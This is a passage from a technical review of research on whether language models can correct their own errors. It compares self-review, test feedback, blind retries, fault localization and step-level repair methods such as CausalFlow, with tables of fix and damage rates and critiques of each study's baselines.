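A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second has a blind spot of 75%. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models could correct the planted errors but mostly didn't start correcting them.

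The result was much weaker for errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved those errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Getting a model to recheck its work can therefore catch some natural errors, but roughly nine in ten apparently require knowledge the model lacks.

### Four outcomes of a review

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, turn the split between noticing and correcting into a classification. A model receives an answer, from itself or from another model, and either keeps it or changes it. They count every change as a "detection". Combined with whether the original answer was right, this gives four regimes, shown here for a customer who should get €120:

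| Regime | Original refund | What the model does | Refund after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | €120 | Keeps it | €120 |
| Inherit-propagate | €60 | Keeps it | €60 |
| Detect-correct | €60 | Changes it | €120 |
| Detect-miscorrect | €60 | Changes it | €90 |

Nilayam and colleagues tested five models on maths and science questions, using self-review and debates in which several copies of a model see each other's answers. How often the models changed an answer varied widely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 changed 21.7% of its answers on review and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 5.2%. The outcome of a change varied less. In all 14 groups of runs they analysed, between 53% and 94% of changes ended in a wrong answer. They conclude that more rounds or more agents can't raise accuracy unless this share falls.

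That conclusion doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. A model could change 100 wrong answers, get 84 of them wrong again, and still gain 16 correct answers. In the paper's own debates on competition maths, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended in a wrong answer, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. The paper attributes part of the gain to majority voting among the copies of the model.

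A change from a right answer to a wrong one, such as from €120 to €60, lowers accuracy but has no regime of its own. The paper counts these changes under detect-miscorrect, on the grounds that they make up less than 2% of all changes. But GPT-4.1's accuracy on the science questions fell by 2.02 percentage points when it reviewed its answers, so at least 2.02% of all its answers must have gone from right to wrong. That is more than 9% of the answers it changed. Unreadable answers, which the paper leaves out of its count of changes, might account for the difference. The four regimes are useful for separating errors the model left alone from errors it tried and failed to fix, but a developer worried about damage also needs a fifth regime for right answers that became wrong.

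### Does the early finding hold for newer models?

In its strong form, that models can't correct their reasoning without help, it no longer does. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models review their answers with no outside information. Pooled over the models, scores rose on every benchmark. The results for two of the newer models, with fix and damage rates worked out from the paper's counts, show how much depends on the task:

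| Model and task | Before | After | Fix rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, logic formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, hard reasoning | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

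For the logic formulas, the model has to find a combination of true and false values that makes the formula true. Finding one is hard, but the model can easily check one by putting the values into the formula, so its review needs no outside evidence. Among the subtasks of the reasoning benchmark, the gain also tended to be larger where two judging models had rated answers as easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

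In the last row, Haiku's total rose even though it lost 77% of its right answers, but only because it had so few to begin with. Its fix rate of 12% is about what fresh guesses at 11% accuracy would produce, so there is little sign that Haiku could distinguish right answers from wrong ones during the review.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) covers more models, though smaller ones. All 29 have open weights, and some are reasoning models. Review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a text, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Some of the gains are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but Llama 3.2 got 71.8% of the same problems right in Reitich's audit. Such a low first score suggests that something was wrong with the first attempt. If so, the review mostly made up for a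 poor set-up, much like the feedback prompt in the 30-word task.

The reasoning models in that study also gave mixed results. One version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.5 points on GSM8K, with a fix rate of 48.1% and a damage rate of 4.2%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 answers and broke 31. About half of Phi's first attempts ran out of space before finishing the reasoning, so its figures don't measure how well it reviews completed work.

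Stronger reasoning models seem to gain little from reviewing their work without guidance. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from fields such as law, maths and the humanities, and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Over five rounds without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points, to reach 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the prompt listed the items an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 percentage points, to reach 98.4%. This is consistent with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models are better at correcting errors than at finding them, but the size of the gap is misleading because a missed checklist item can give away part of the answer.

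*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found only marginal gains for reasoning models, and suggested that these models already correct themselves while working out their first answer. DeepSeek-R1's recovery from planted errors fits this explanation.

The 2023 finding still holds only where the model can't easily check an answer against the question. In those cases, review adds little for strong models and can still do harm. Liu and Meng's mixed results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with this. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know how those would do.

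### Repeated bug-fixing with no goal and no tests

Most of these reviews run for a few rounds at most. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, repeatedly look for bugs in C++ programs. People had submitted the programs as solutions to 20 programming-contest problems, and the study used 40 per problem, some correct and some not. In every round, the model saw only the current program, with no memory of earlier rounds, no test results, and no description of what the program should do. After each round, hidden tests, about 23 per problem, checked whether the program was correct.

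The model worked in one of two ways. With small edits, it named the single most important bug, if there was one, and replaced only the lines concerned. With whole-file edits, it wrote out the complete corrected program. The table gives the rates per round at temperature zero:

| Model and starting code | Fix rate, small edits | Damage rate, small edits | Fix rate, whole file | Damage rate, whole file |
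|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, correct code | 0.062 | 0.293 | 0.040 | 0.165 |
| Flash-Lite, incorrect code | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.101 | 0.073 |
| Qwen, correct code | 0.041 | 0.424 | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| Qwen, incorrect code | 0.004 | 0.440 | 0.019 | 0.063 |

A run that starts from correct code can have a fix rate because the rates cover all its rounds, and later rounds may repair a program that the model broke earlier. The 0.062 in the first row is therefore the rate at which Flash-Lite repaired damage it had done itself. It broke correct code at almost five times that rate.

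The only favourable case is Flash-Lite rewriting whole files that were incorrect at the start, where the fix rate exceeds the damage rate. The long-run accuracy formula gives 58% for that loop and 20% for the same loop starting from correct code. The two figures would be the same if the rates were constant, as the formula assumes.

Small edits did more damage than full rewrites in every row, even though they leave most of the program alone. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, whereas a small edit may need a second one elsewhere to make sense. They also suspect that a model often tends toward one correct version of a program. It can produce that version in a full rewrite, but when it can only patch, its edits conflict with a different solution that may have been fine.

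The two prompts differed in more than the size of the edit. The small-edit prompt made the model describe the program and name a bug before changing anything, while the whole-file prompt asked only for the finished code. Being told to name a bug may encourage a model to find one. The experiment therefore shows that this way of making small edits was worse, but not how much of the difference was due to the size of the edits.

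Many runs never settled on a final version. At temperature zero, a model without memory responds to the same program the same way each time, so once an earlier version returns, the loop repeats forever. In one run, Flash-Lite removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation and restored it in the next round, giving a confident explanation both times. Some cycles alternate between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the "repaired" code works depends on which round the loop stops in. Small edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file edits did.

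Wang-Lin and colleagues then looked for the source of this tendency to edit in Qwen's activations (the numbers it computes while reading). They asked Qwen whether each program contained a bug, and compared its activations for programs where it was confident of a bug with those where it was confident there was none. The average difference gives a direction, which they could add to the activations or subtract from them during the bug-fixing loop. Subtracting it stopped all editing, so every correct program stayed correct but no incorrect one was fixed. When they added it strongly, Qwen reported a bug in a correct program that prints "Hello, World!".

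Because the direction comes from Qwen's own verdicts, it tracks Qwen's judgment that there is a bug, which may be wrong. Like the prompts that stress confidence, turning it down makes Qwen less likely to change its answers, whether they are right or wrong.

These results come from two small models and short programs, typically about 40 lines long. The models also lacked the problem statement, which makes the task unusually hard. A program that adds 1 to a length may be right for one problem and wrong for another, so even an expert programmer would often have to guess. A coding agent is normally given the user's request and can run the program.

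## Does feedback from tests beat a fresh attempt?

Running a program's tests gives a repair loop evidence that self-review lacks. A failed test can show the input, the expected result and what the program returned. But we can credit the feedback only if the loop succeeds more often than the same number of fresh attempts without feedback. In the refund example, three such attempts produce a success about 66% of the time.

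Evaluations often don't compare test feedback with fresh attempts. *SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent plans a change to a program, a second makes it and a third runs the tests. The paper attributes a gain of 17.4 percentage points over the first pass to up to three rounds of test feedback. Its baselines are a single prompt and a single agent. It doesn't test the same number of fresh attempts, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain plain retries would have produced.

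In a fair comparison, retries without feedback also stop as soon as a program passes its tests, so the only difference is that the repair prompt includes the test results.

The budget should also be counted in tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write, because a repair prompt that contains the failed program and its test output can use many more tokens than a fresh attempt. If one repair uses as many tokens as two blind retries, three repairs should be compared with six retries, and the success rate that repair must beat in the refund example rises from 66% to 88%.

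*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repair with fresh attempts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a set of programming problems. It divided the success rate with repair by the success rate of fresh attempts alone at the same budget. Repair was often no better, especially when the budget was small, but it did better when the first attempts were more varied.

### Which part of the feedback helps?

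A repair prompt usually combines the failed program, some facts about the failure and an instruction to try again. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested these parts separately on short Python problems, using three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. İşcan selected 290 task-model pairs for which eight earlier attempts had all failed the public tests.

Each arm of the experiment then got four new attempts at each unit. A unit counted as solved if at least one of these attempts passed both the public tests and a second set of tests never shown in any prompt.

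| What the model saw besides the task | Units solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind retry) | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Facts about the failure | 15 |
| Its failed program and the facts | 26 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |

The facts were up to six public tests that the program had failed, with their inputs and required outputs. The generic bullet points were a placebo that matched the facts in number and layout but contained nothing about the task.

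Every arm was tested on the same units, so İşcan could count the units that one arm solved and another did not. Blind retries solved 25 units that showing the failed program did not, while showing the failed program solved 7 that blind retries did not. If the two were equally good, each of these 32 units would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split this lopsided in favour of blind retries would occur about once in a thousand experiments. Adding the facts beat the failed program alone by 21 to 3, and beat the generic bullet points by 22 to 7. İşcan had written down these three comparisons before generating the new attempts, though an earlier run on the same units had suggested the first two.

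The content of feedback therefore mattered in this experiment, because bullet points without facts did little. But the facts only offset the harm from including the failed program, since the models solved as many units with both in the prompt as with neither.

Each of the two arms that solved 26 units solved 20 that the other missed. Feedback may help with a different kind of task, but chance could also produce this split. In a sixth arm, İşcan added only the instruction to "write a corrected, different solution" to a blind retry. This arm solved 23 units. Although its prompt was almost the same as the plain blind retry's, it solved 15 units that plain blind retries missed and missed 18 that they solved. It also solved 19 units that were missed when the model was shown its failed program, and missed only 4 that were solved that way, so the instruction probably didn't cause the harm. The old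 code or the length it adds to the prompt could still be the cause.

Whether feedback beats a fresh attempt may depend on how close the failed program is to working. In the 109 units where the best earlier program passed at least a third of the public tests, retries given the program with facts solved ten more units than blind retries. Where the earlier program passed none, they solved eight fewer. İşcan found this split only after seeing the results. In later experiments on the near misses, showing the model its code or a record of the program's execution did no better than a placebo of the same shape.

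The 22-to-7 result for facts is also less secure than it looks. In a separate sample of 60 units, the generic bullet points did better in three of the four units where the results differed, though four is too few to settle anything. İşcan's follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (2026), trained similar models on information about errors and again found no advantage over matched placebos that it could attribute to the content.

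### Why the old program gets in the way

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a similar comparison on all 378 tasks of one of the benchmarks, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming. Each model made a first attempt and then up to eight retries. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the total number of output tokens in brackets:

| What the retry prompt added | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
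|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| Failed program, notice that it was wrong | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| Failed program, test output | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| Failed program, test output, request for a diagnosis | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. Test feedback raised that by 12.2 points, but the result was still 6.1 points lower than with blind retries.

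Verma found no measurable benefit from showing the model the test output instead of only telling it that its program had failed, which conflicts with İşcan's result for facts. The choice of tasks may explain some of this, because İşcan kept only tasks on which eight attempts had already failed. It is therefore uncertain whether the details of a failure help models this small, but both studies found that seeing the failed program hurts.

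Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, meaning that the model stays close to the program it is shown. When the model saw its own earlier program, it produced a near copy in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. Prompt length alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding two solved programs for other tasks made no measurable difference. Asking the model for a diagnosis reduced the copying but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as blind retries.

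Staying close to a program does less harm when the program is nearly right. Verma compared six set-ups, including models from a second developer. A model that solved 20% of the tasks at first scored 13.8 points lower when shown its failed program, while one that solved 71% scored 1.9 points lower. On this evidence, feedback should do little harm to strong models, but these results don't show that it helps them.

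### Larger models and the price of an attempt

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared repair with blind retries on four larger models and 164 Python problems. Both methods had five attempts per problem, counting the first:

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with blind retries | Tokens, repair | Tokens, blind retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
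| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

As models improve, repair goes from trailing blind retries to beating them, which fits Verma's trend. But the leads are small. With the 70-billion-parameter model, repair solves four more problems. Arimbur also used temperature zero for repair and 0.8 for blind retries, so the feedback was not the only difference between the two methods.

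The token counts don't support Arimbur's conclusion that repair is always more efficient, because the repair loop stopped when a program passed, while the blind method drew all five samples for every problem. Llama 3.3 70B solved about 83% of the problems on its first attempt, so a blind loop that stopped at the first success would rarely have needed all five samples. By a rough calculation, it would have used 60,000 to 80,000 tokens, fewer than repair did.

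Arimbur's breakdown by type of error suggests where feedback is most useful. Across the seven models in the study, repair fixed about 77% of the programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave the wrong answer. An error message identifies an undefined name exactly, while a wrong answer shows only that something in the logic is off. The study did not run blind retries for each type of error, so some of the 77% may be errors that any new attempt would avoid.

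### Pointing at the suspicious lines

Tests can also suggest where a fault is. If a line runs mostly in tests that fail, it is more likely to contain the fault than a line that runs mostly in tests that pass. A standard formula, named after Ochiai, turns this into a score:

suspiciousness = n_fail / √(N_fail × (n_fail + n_pass))

Here n_fail and n_pass are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line, and N_fail is the number of all failing tests. Suppose the shop calculates refunds with a short function that still contains the old two-week rule. Three tests check an order of €120 after 5, 20 and 40 days, and the correct refunds are €120, €120 and nothing:

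| Line | 5 days (passes) | 20 days (fails) | 40 days (passes) | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if days > 30:` | runs | runs | runs | 0.58 |
| `return 0` | | | runs | 0 |
| `if days > 14:` | runs | runs | | 0.71 |
| `return price / 2` | | runs | | 1 |
| `return price` | runs | | | 0 |

The line that halves the refund runs only in the failing test, so it gets the highest score. The method depends on tests that take different paths through the program. In a function without branches, every test runs every line and all the scores are equal.

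Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested whether such scores help a model to repair a program. Three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters produced 488 failing programs. For each program on which the method could be used, Jha compared three kinds of attempt, with 16 of each:

- A fresh attempt, in which the model wrote a new solution from the task alone.
- A localized edit, in which the model replaced the most suspicious lines and the rest of the program stayed as it was.
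- A random edit, in which the model replaced equally many lines of code elsewhere in the program.

The random edit is the control. Without it, we couldn't tell whether the localized edit succeeded because the location was right or merely because small edits work well.

With the public tests, the method could be used on only 44 of the 488 failures (9.0%), those with a failing test and a usable set of suspicious lines. Another 212 programs passed every public test and failed only hidden ones, so a loop triggered by a visible failure would never have started on them. Jha therefore also calculated the scores with a stronger set of tests, which a deployed loop would not have. This raised the number of usable programs to 177.

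On those programs, localized edits solved 3 that fresh attempts did not, and fresh attempts solved 40 that localized edits did not. For a fourth model, from another developer, the corresponding counts were 0 and 25. One of the original three models, Gemma 4, showed no clear difference. With public tests only, the counts were 2 and 10, which also favours fresh attempts but is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

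Localized edits beat random edits 11 to 1 across the three models combined, but the difference wasn't clear in any single model. The location probably contains some information, but not enough to make up for the narrowness of the edit.

In 48.9% of localized edits, the model wrote back exactly the code that Jha had removed. The refund function illustrates why. With `if days > 14:` before the gap and `return price` after it, a reduced refund is a plausible way to fill the gap. The surrounding code suggests the same mistake again, and the model receives no test output that would contradict it. The experiment therefore tests only whether it helps to show the model where to edit, without explaining the error. Larger edits, which typically covered five lines instead of one, also did worse than fresh attempts.

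Localized edits took 21.7 generated tokens on average, against 371.1 for a fresh solution, so all 16 edits together used about as many tokens as one fresh attempt. Those 16 edits solved 6.8% of the programs, while a single fresh attempt solved 10.1% on average and 16 fresh attempts solved 27.8%. Localized edits solved more only when the token budget was too small for one fresh solution. These counts exclude prompt tokens, which favours the edits because their prompts contain the rest of the program.

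Jha's result concerns single functions, which a model can rewrite with little compute. Luan and colleagues studied whole traces of multi-agent systems and found that targeted intervention did better than plain reruns.

### Advice that would have helped from the start

Feedback can beat blind retries even when it contains no details of the particular failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. When a program failed, a fixed table supplied advice for that type of failure, such as to grasp the object at its centre. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one, and the simulator reset the scene.

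Within five retries, this advice rescued 85.3% of 252 failures, compared with 68.3% for blind retries. The lead was still about 15 points when both methods had the same token budget. But advice chosen for a different type of failure rescued 86.1%, and so did one fixed piece of advice for each task. The model apparently benefited from general instructions about the task, and matching them to the failure made no detectable difference.

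If so, the advice should be in the first prompt. In 700 new scenes, including it from the start raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, the success rate was 92.4%, compared with 89.6% when the advice came only after a failure, but this difference could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues had found that Self-Refine's 30-word task also left useful instructions out of the first prompt.

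When Aphale and Singh also showed the model its failed program and asked for an edit, the same advice rescued only 21.4% of the failures. The new wording of the request may explain some of the drop, but the result is consistent with anchoring on the failed program. General advice can also be wrong for a particular task. One task required the arm to grip a nut by its rim, and the advice to grasp objects at the centre lowered the share of rescued failures from 97.5% to 82.5%.

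### Coding agents on real software

A coding agent would need a lot of compute to rewrite a large project from scratch, so feedback from tests could be more useful there than on short functions. This depends on the tests being correct, and the agent usually has to write them itself.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, separated the two jobs. One agent reads the bug report and writes a test that fails on the faulty code. A second agent then revises its repair up to five times with the results of that test, which it can't change. The table gives the share of bugs solved on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software tasks:

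| Model and benchmark | No test feedback | Tests written by the same model | Tests from the benchmark's hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6, Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 69.4% |

Qwen solved fewer bugs with its own tests than with no tests. It solved 61.2% without tests and 65.3% with GPT-5.6's tests. Only 22.2% of Qwen's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct repair, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's. Since Qwen's own tests lowered its rate below 61.2%, it must have changed at least some correct repairs to satisfy a wrong test.

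GPT-5.6's gain of 4.2 points is good evidence that a strong model with good tests can improve its repairs. But the baseline had no extra attempts, so the gain isn't evidence that feedback beats a fresh attempt. Retrying without feedback, and using the same tests only to decide when to stop, might have gained some of those points too.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, tested how well coding agents perform when they can't run tests, using 200 tasks from SWE-bench and two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. When the instructions forbade running tests and the necessary software was missing, the agents' solve rate fell by only 1.25 percentage points on average. When the researchers blocked test commands outright for Claude Code, it solved 63 of 100 tasks instead of 67. None of these differences is statistically significant, but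 with 100 tasks per comparison, the study could easily miss a real benefit of a few points.

The agents' own tests often did not reveal the problem. In 81% to 100% of the cases that the commercial agents got wrong, the final program had passed the agent's checks. An agent working from the old refund policy will write a test that expects €60, and its program will pass.

On SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary Claude Code run used about as many tokens as two and a half runs with tests forbidden. Codex used almost as many tokens without tests as with them on the same tasks. Claude Code could use the saved tokens for more attempts, but picking the best one would still require a reliable check.

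None of these experiments compares feedback with an equal budget of blind retries in a frontier agent, so we don't know whether feedback would lose that comparison as it did in small models. Other work suggests that fresh attempts remain useful. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), letting an agent work for longer helped most at first. Once that gain levelled off, most of the further improvement for the same waiting time came from running fresh attempts in parallel and using a verifier to choose among them.

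Anchoring may affect frontier agents too. *SWE-Residual* (2026) had five of them continue work that another agent left behind, and they succeeded much less often than from a clean start. In the failed runs, they tended to infer what remained to be done from the existing work, without checking that work against the original request.

A retry can keep part of an earlier attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) stops a run that is likely to fail and starts a new one without the old conversation, but offers the earlier code changes as an optional, unverified patch. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses earlier runs instead of starting each new run from scratch. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the cost of repeated sampling by up to 17.4%, while success rates stayed the same or rose by up to 3.8%.

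## How does targeted repair of a single step work, and what has it achieved?

Targeted repair replaces one step and keeps everything before it. It could be most useful in long tasks, where starting over discards a lot of correct work. The hard part is choosing which step to replace. CausalFlow, which Bonagiri and colleagues presented in May 2026, chooses it by changing each step in turn and checking whether the run then succeeds.

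### CausalFlow on the refund

The agent first has to record its run in a fixed format. Each step has a type, such as reasoning, tool call, tool response or final answer, and a list of the earlier steps it depends on. In the refund trace, step 2 is a tool call that searches for the policy, and step 3 is reasoning that depends on the result. To be safe, CausalFlow assumes that each step depends on every earlier step, so replacing step 2 means redoing steps 3 to 6.

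After the verifier rejects the €60 refund, CausalFlow goes through every step except the last:

1. A language model receives the task, the earlier steps, the step under test, the wrong result and any error messages. It proposes K = 3 corrected versions of the step, each with as small an edit as possible.
2. The first version replaces the original step. Everything before it stays, and the system redoes everything after it.
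3. If the verifier accepts the new result, CausalFlow flags the step as responsible and moves on to the next step. If not, it tries the next version.
4. Among the replacements that led to success, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the least text.

The flag in step 3 is the causal responsibility score:

CRS(sᵢ) = max over k = 1, …, K of V(τ[i ← sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾])

Here τ is the failed trace, sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th proposal for step i, and τ[i ← sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾] is the trace after the replacement and the rerun. V is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. For the refund, the search might go like this:

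| Step | Example of a proposal | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | Look it up by customer name | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2. Search for the policy | Search for "refund policy in force today" | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3. Apply the two-week limit | Check the date on the policy page first | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 4. Look up the payment card | Look up the card used for this order | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 5. Refund €60 | Refund €120 | 1 | 1 |

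This takes 12 partial reruns and flags three steps. The score can't rank them, because one success in three tries gets the same score as three. Step 1 could also score 1 if the new search at step 2 happened to find the current policy.

The smallest-change rule doesn't fully settle which repair to use either. The paper's formula compares replacements for the same step, so it doesn't choose between steps 2, 3 and 5. Choosing the smallest edit overall would select the superficial patch at step 5. The published algorithm also stops testing a step after its first success, so each step has at most one successful replacement unless a later stage generates more.

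A replacement can produce a success without correcting anything. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a model failed at a task given in pieces, though it succeeded when given the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it redo the later ones. In 48.4% of 157 failures on tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, at least one such replacement led to success. Some of these successes probably came from regenerating the later replies rather than from the replacement itself. Even so, a score of 1 shows only that the run can succeed after a change at that step, which doesn't mean the new step is correct.

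### Results on four benchmarks

Bonagiri and colleagues tested CausalFlow on maths problems (GSM8K), short Python problems (MBPP), questions that need repeated web searches (SealQA Hard), and medical questions that need web browsing (MedBrowseComp). They used Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite for maths, GPT-5 Chat for code and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for browsing.

They compared it with Self-Refine and with Self-Reflection, a method that tells the model its answer was wrong, asks for a written diagnosis and has it answer once more. The table gives the number of failures that each method repaired:

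| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | 5 of 171 (2.9%) | 35 of 164 (21.3%) |
| MBPP | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | 384 of 478 (80.3%) | 267 of 473 (56.4%) |
| SealQA Hard | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | 27 of 162 (16.7%) | 28 of 162 (17.3%) |
| MedBrowseComp | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | 12 of 315 (3.8%) | 21 of 315 (6.7%) |

In total, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. The model calls, including the first attempts, cost about $85, or between 5 and 51 cents per repaired failure, depending on the benchmark.

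On MBPP, both other methods repaired more failures than CausalFlow. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that their repairs changed less of the text, but someone who just wants a working program would choose Self-Refine here. GPT-5 Chat's first score of about 51% is surprisingly low for such short problems. Some of the failures may come from the set-up, and a general rewrite might fix those easily.

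The methods started from different failures. On GSM8K, the fixed format for recording steps lowered first-attempt accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, so CausalFlow had about twice as many failures to repair. After its 173 repairs, the agent had 1,162 correct answers, the same number as the model got in a single pass without the format. Self-Reflection reached 1,190. CausalFlow's repair rate of 52.4% therefore partly reflects errors that its own recording format caused. The format made less difference on the other benchmarks, and on two of them the agent started with higher accuracy than the single pass.

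### What the other methods broke

The paper doesn't report how many right answers each method broke, but its tables contain enough to calculate it:

broken = right before + repaired − right after

On SealQA Hard, Self-Refine started with 92 right answers and repaired 27, which should have given 119. It ended with 95, so 24 right answers must have become wrong. The last column below is this calculation, not a result from the paper:

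| Benchmark and method | Right before | Repaired | Right after | Implied broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Self-Refine | 1,148 | 5 | about 1,148 | about 5 |
| GSM8K, Self-Reflection | 1,155 | 35 | 1,190 | 0 |
| MBPP, Self-Refine | 496 | 384 | 880 | 0 |
| MBPP, Self-Reflection | 501 | 267 | 768 | 0 |
| SealQA Hard, Self-Refine | 92 | 27 | 95 | 24 |
| SealQA Hard, Self-Reflection | 92 | 28 | 94 | 26 |
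| MedBrowseComp, Self-Refine | 169 | 12 | 162 | 19 |
| MedBrowseComp, Self-Reflection | 169 | 21 | 152 | 38 |

The implied damage rates on the two browsing benchmarks range from 11% to 28%. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on MedBrowseComp to critiques of the whole answer, which can lead the agent to discard correct reasoning along with the error.

But Self-Reflection reworks only rejected answers, according to its prompts, so its losses may come from inconsistent grading. It broke no right answers on GSM8K and MBPP, and the losses appear on the benchmarks where a language model grades the answers. An inconsistent grader would also make the repair counts unreliable, because it would probably accept some wrong answers when grading them a second time.

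CausalFlow cannot turn a right answer wrong, because it works only on known failures. If Self-Refine and Self-Reflection had also kept all 92 of their right answers on SealQA Hard, they would have gained 10.6 and 11.0 percentage points, close to CausalFlow's 12.6. On MedBrowseComp, CausalFlow would still be far ahead, with a gain of 30.8 points against 4.3 for Self-Reflection.

### Problems with the repair rates

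The most serious problem is the correct answer in the repair prompt, despite the instruction not to use it directly. Bonagiri and colleagues tested how much it matters by removing it and measuring the share of individual proposals that succeeded:

| Benchmark | Failed traces compared | With the correct answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98 | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| MBPP | 68 | 54.3% | 60.6% |
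| SealQA Hard | 21 | 62.6% | 41.4% |
| MedBrowseComp | 61 | 64.7% | 58.7% |

The CausalFlow paper argues that having the correct answer matters more in web research because there are many possible repairs and no program can check the result. That is plausible, but it also means that the instruction didn't stop the answer from helping. A deployed agent wouldn't have the answer, and web research is where CausalFlow is supposed to have its main advantage.

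The test can't show what the overall repair rate would be without the answer. On SealQA Hard, 62.6% of single proposals succeeded in this sample, but the main experiment repaired only 21.9% of failures with three proposals for every step. Either the 21 traces must have been unusually easy to repair, or the set-up was different.

Giving an agent the answer doesn't always help, as the maths and code results show. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared several kinds of hints for failed agents. A hint that named the failed check but gave no values led to recovery in 45% of cases, significantly more often than resampling. More specific hints, nearly half of which contained the correct total, did no better.

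CausalFlow also executed fewer of its reruns than the description of the method suggests. On MBPP, the system ran the repaired programs against their tests. For the browsing tasks, a language model evaluated the modified trace instead. In the refund example, a model would read the trace with the better search query and judge whether the customer would have received €120. The paper contradicts itself on GSM8K. One passage of the appendix lists it among the tasks with real execution, but the description of the experiment gives it a predicted outcome.

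Bonagiri and colleagues checked by hand 30 browsing repairs from each benchmark. They judged 20 of 22 repairs correct on SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on MedBrowseComp, and could not judge the rest. Adjusting for these results lowered the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%, respectively. If all eight unclear SealQA repairs were wrong, that benchmark's rate would fall to 14.6%.

The other methods had fewer chances to succeed. Self-Reflection gave one new answer per failure. CausalFlow could make three proposals per step, and failed GSM8K traces in a later test averaged about eight steps, so it could make about 25 attempts per failure. On the browsing tasks, the other methods were also limited to the pages from a single search run, while CausalFlow could propose a new query. The experiment didn't include blind retries with an equal budget, so it can't show that finding the responsible step is better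 than trying again.
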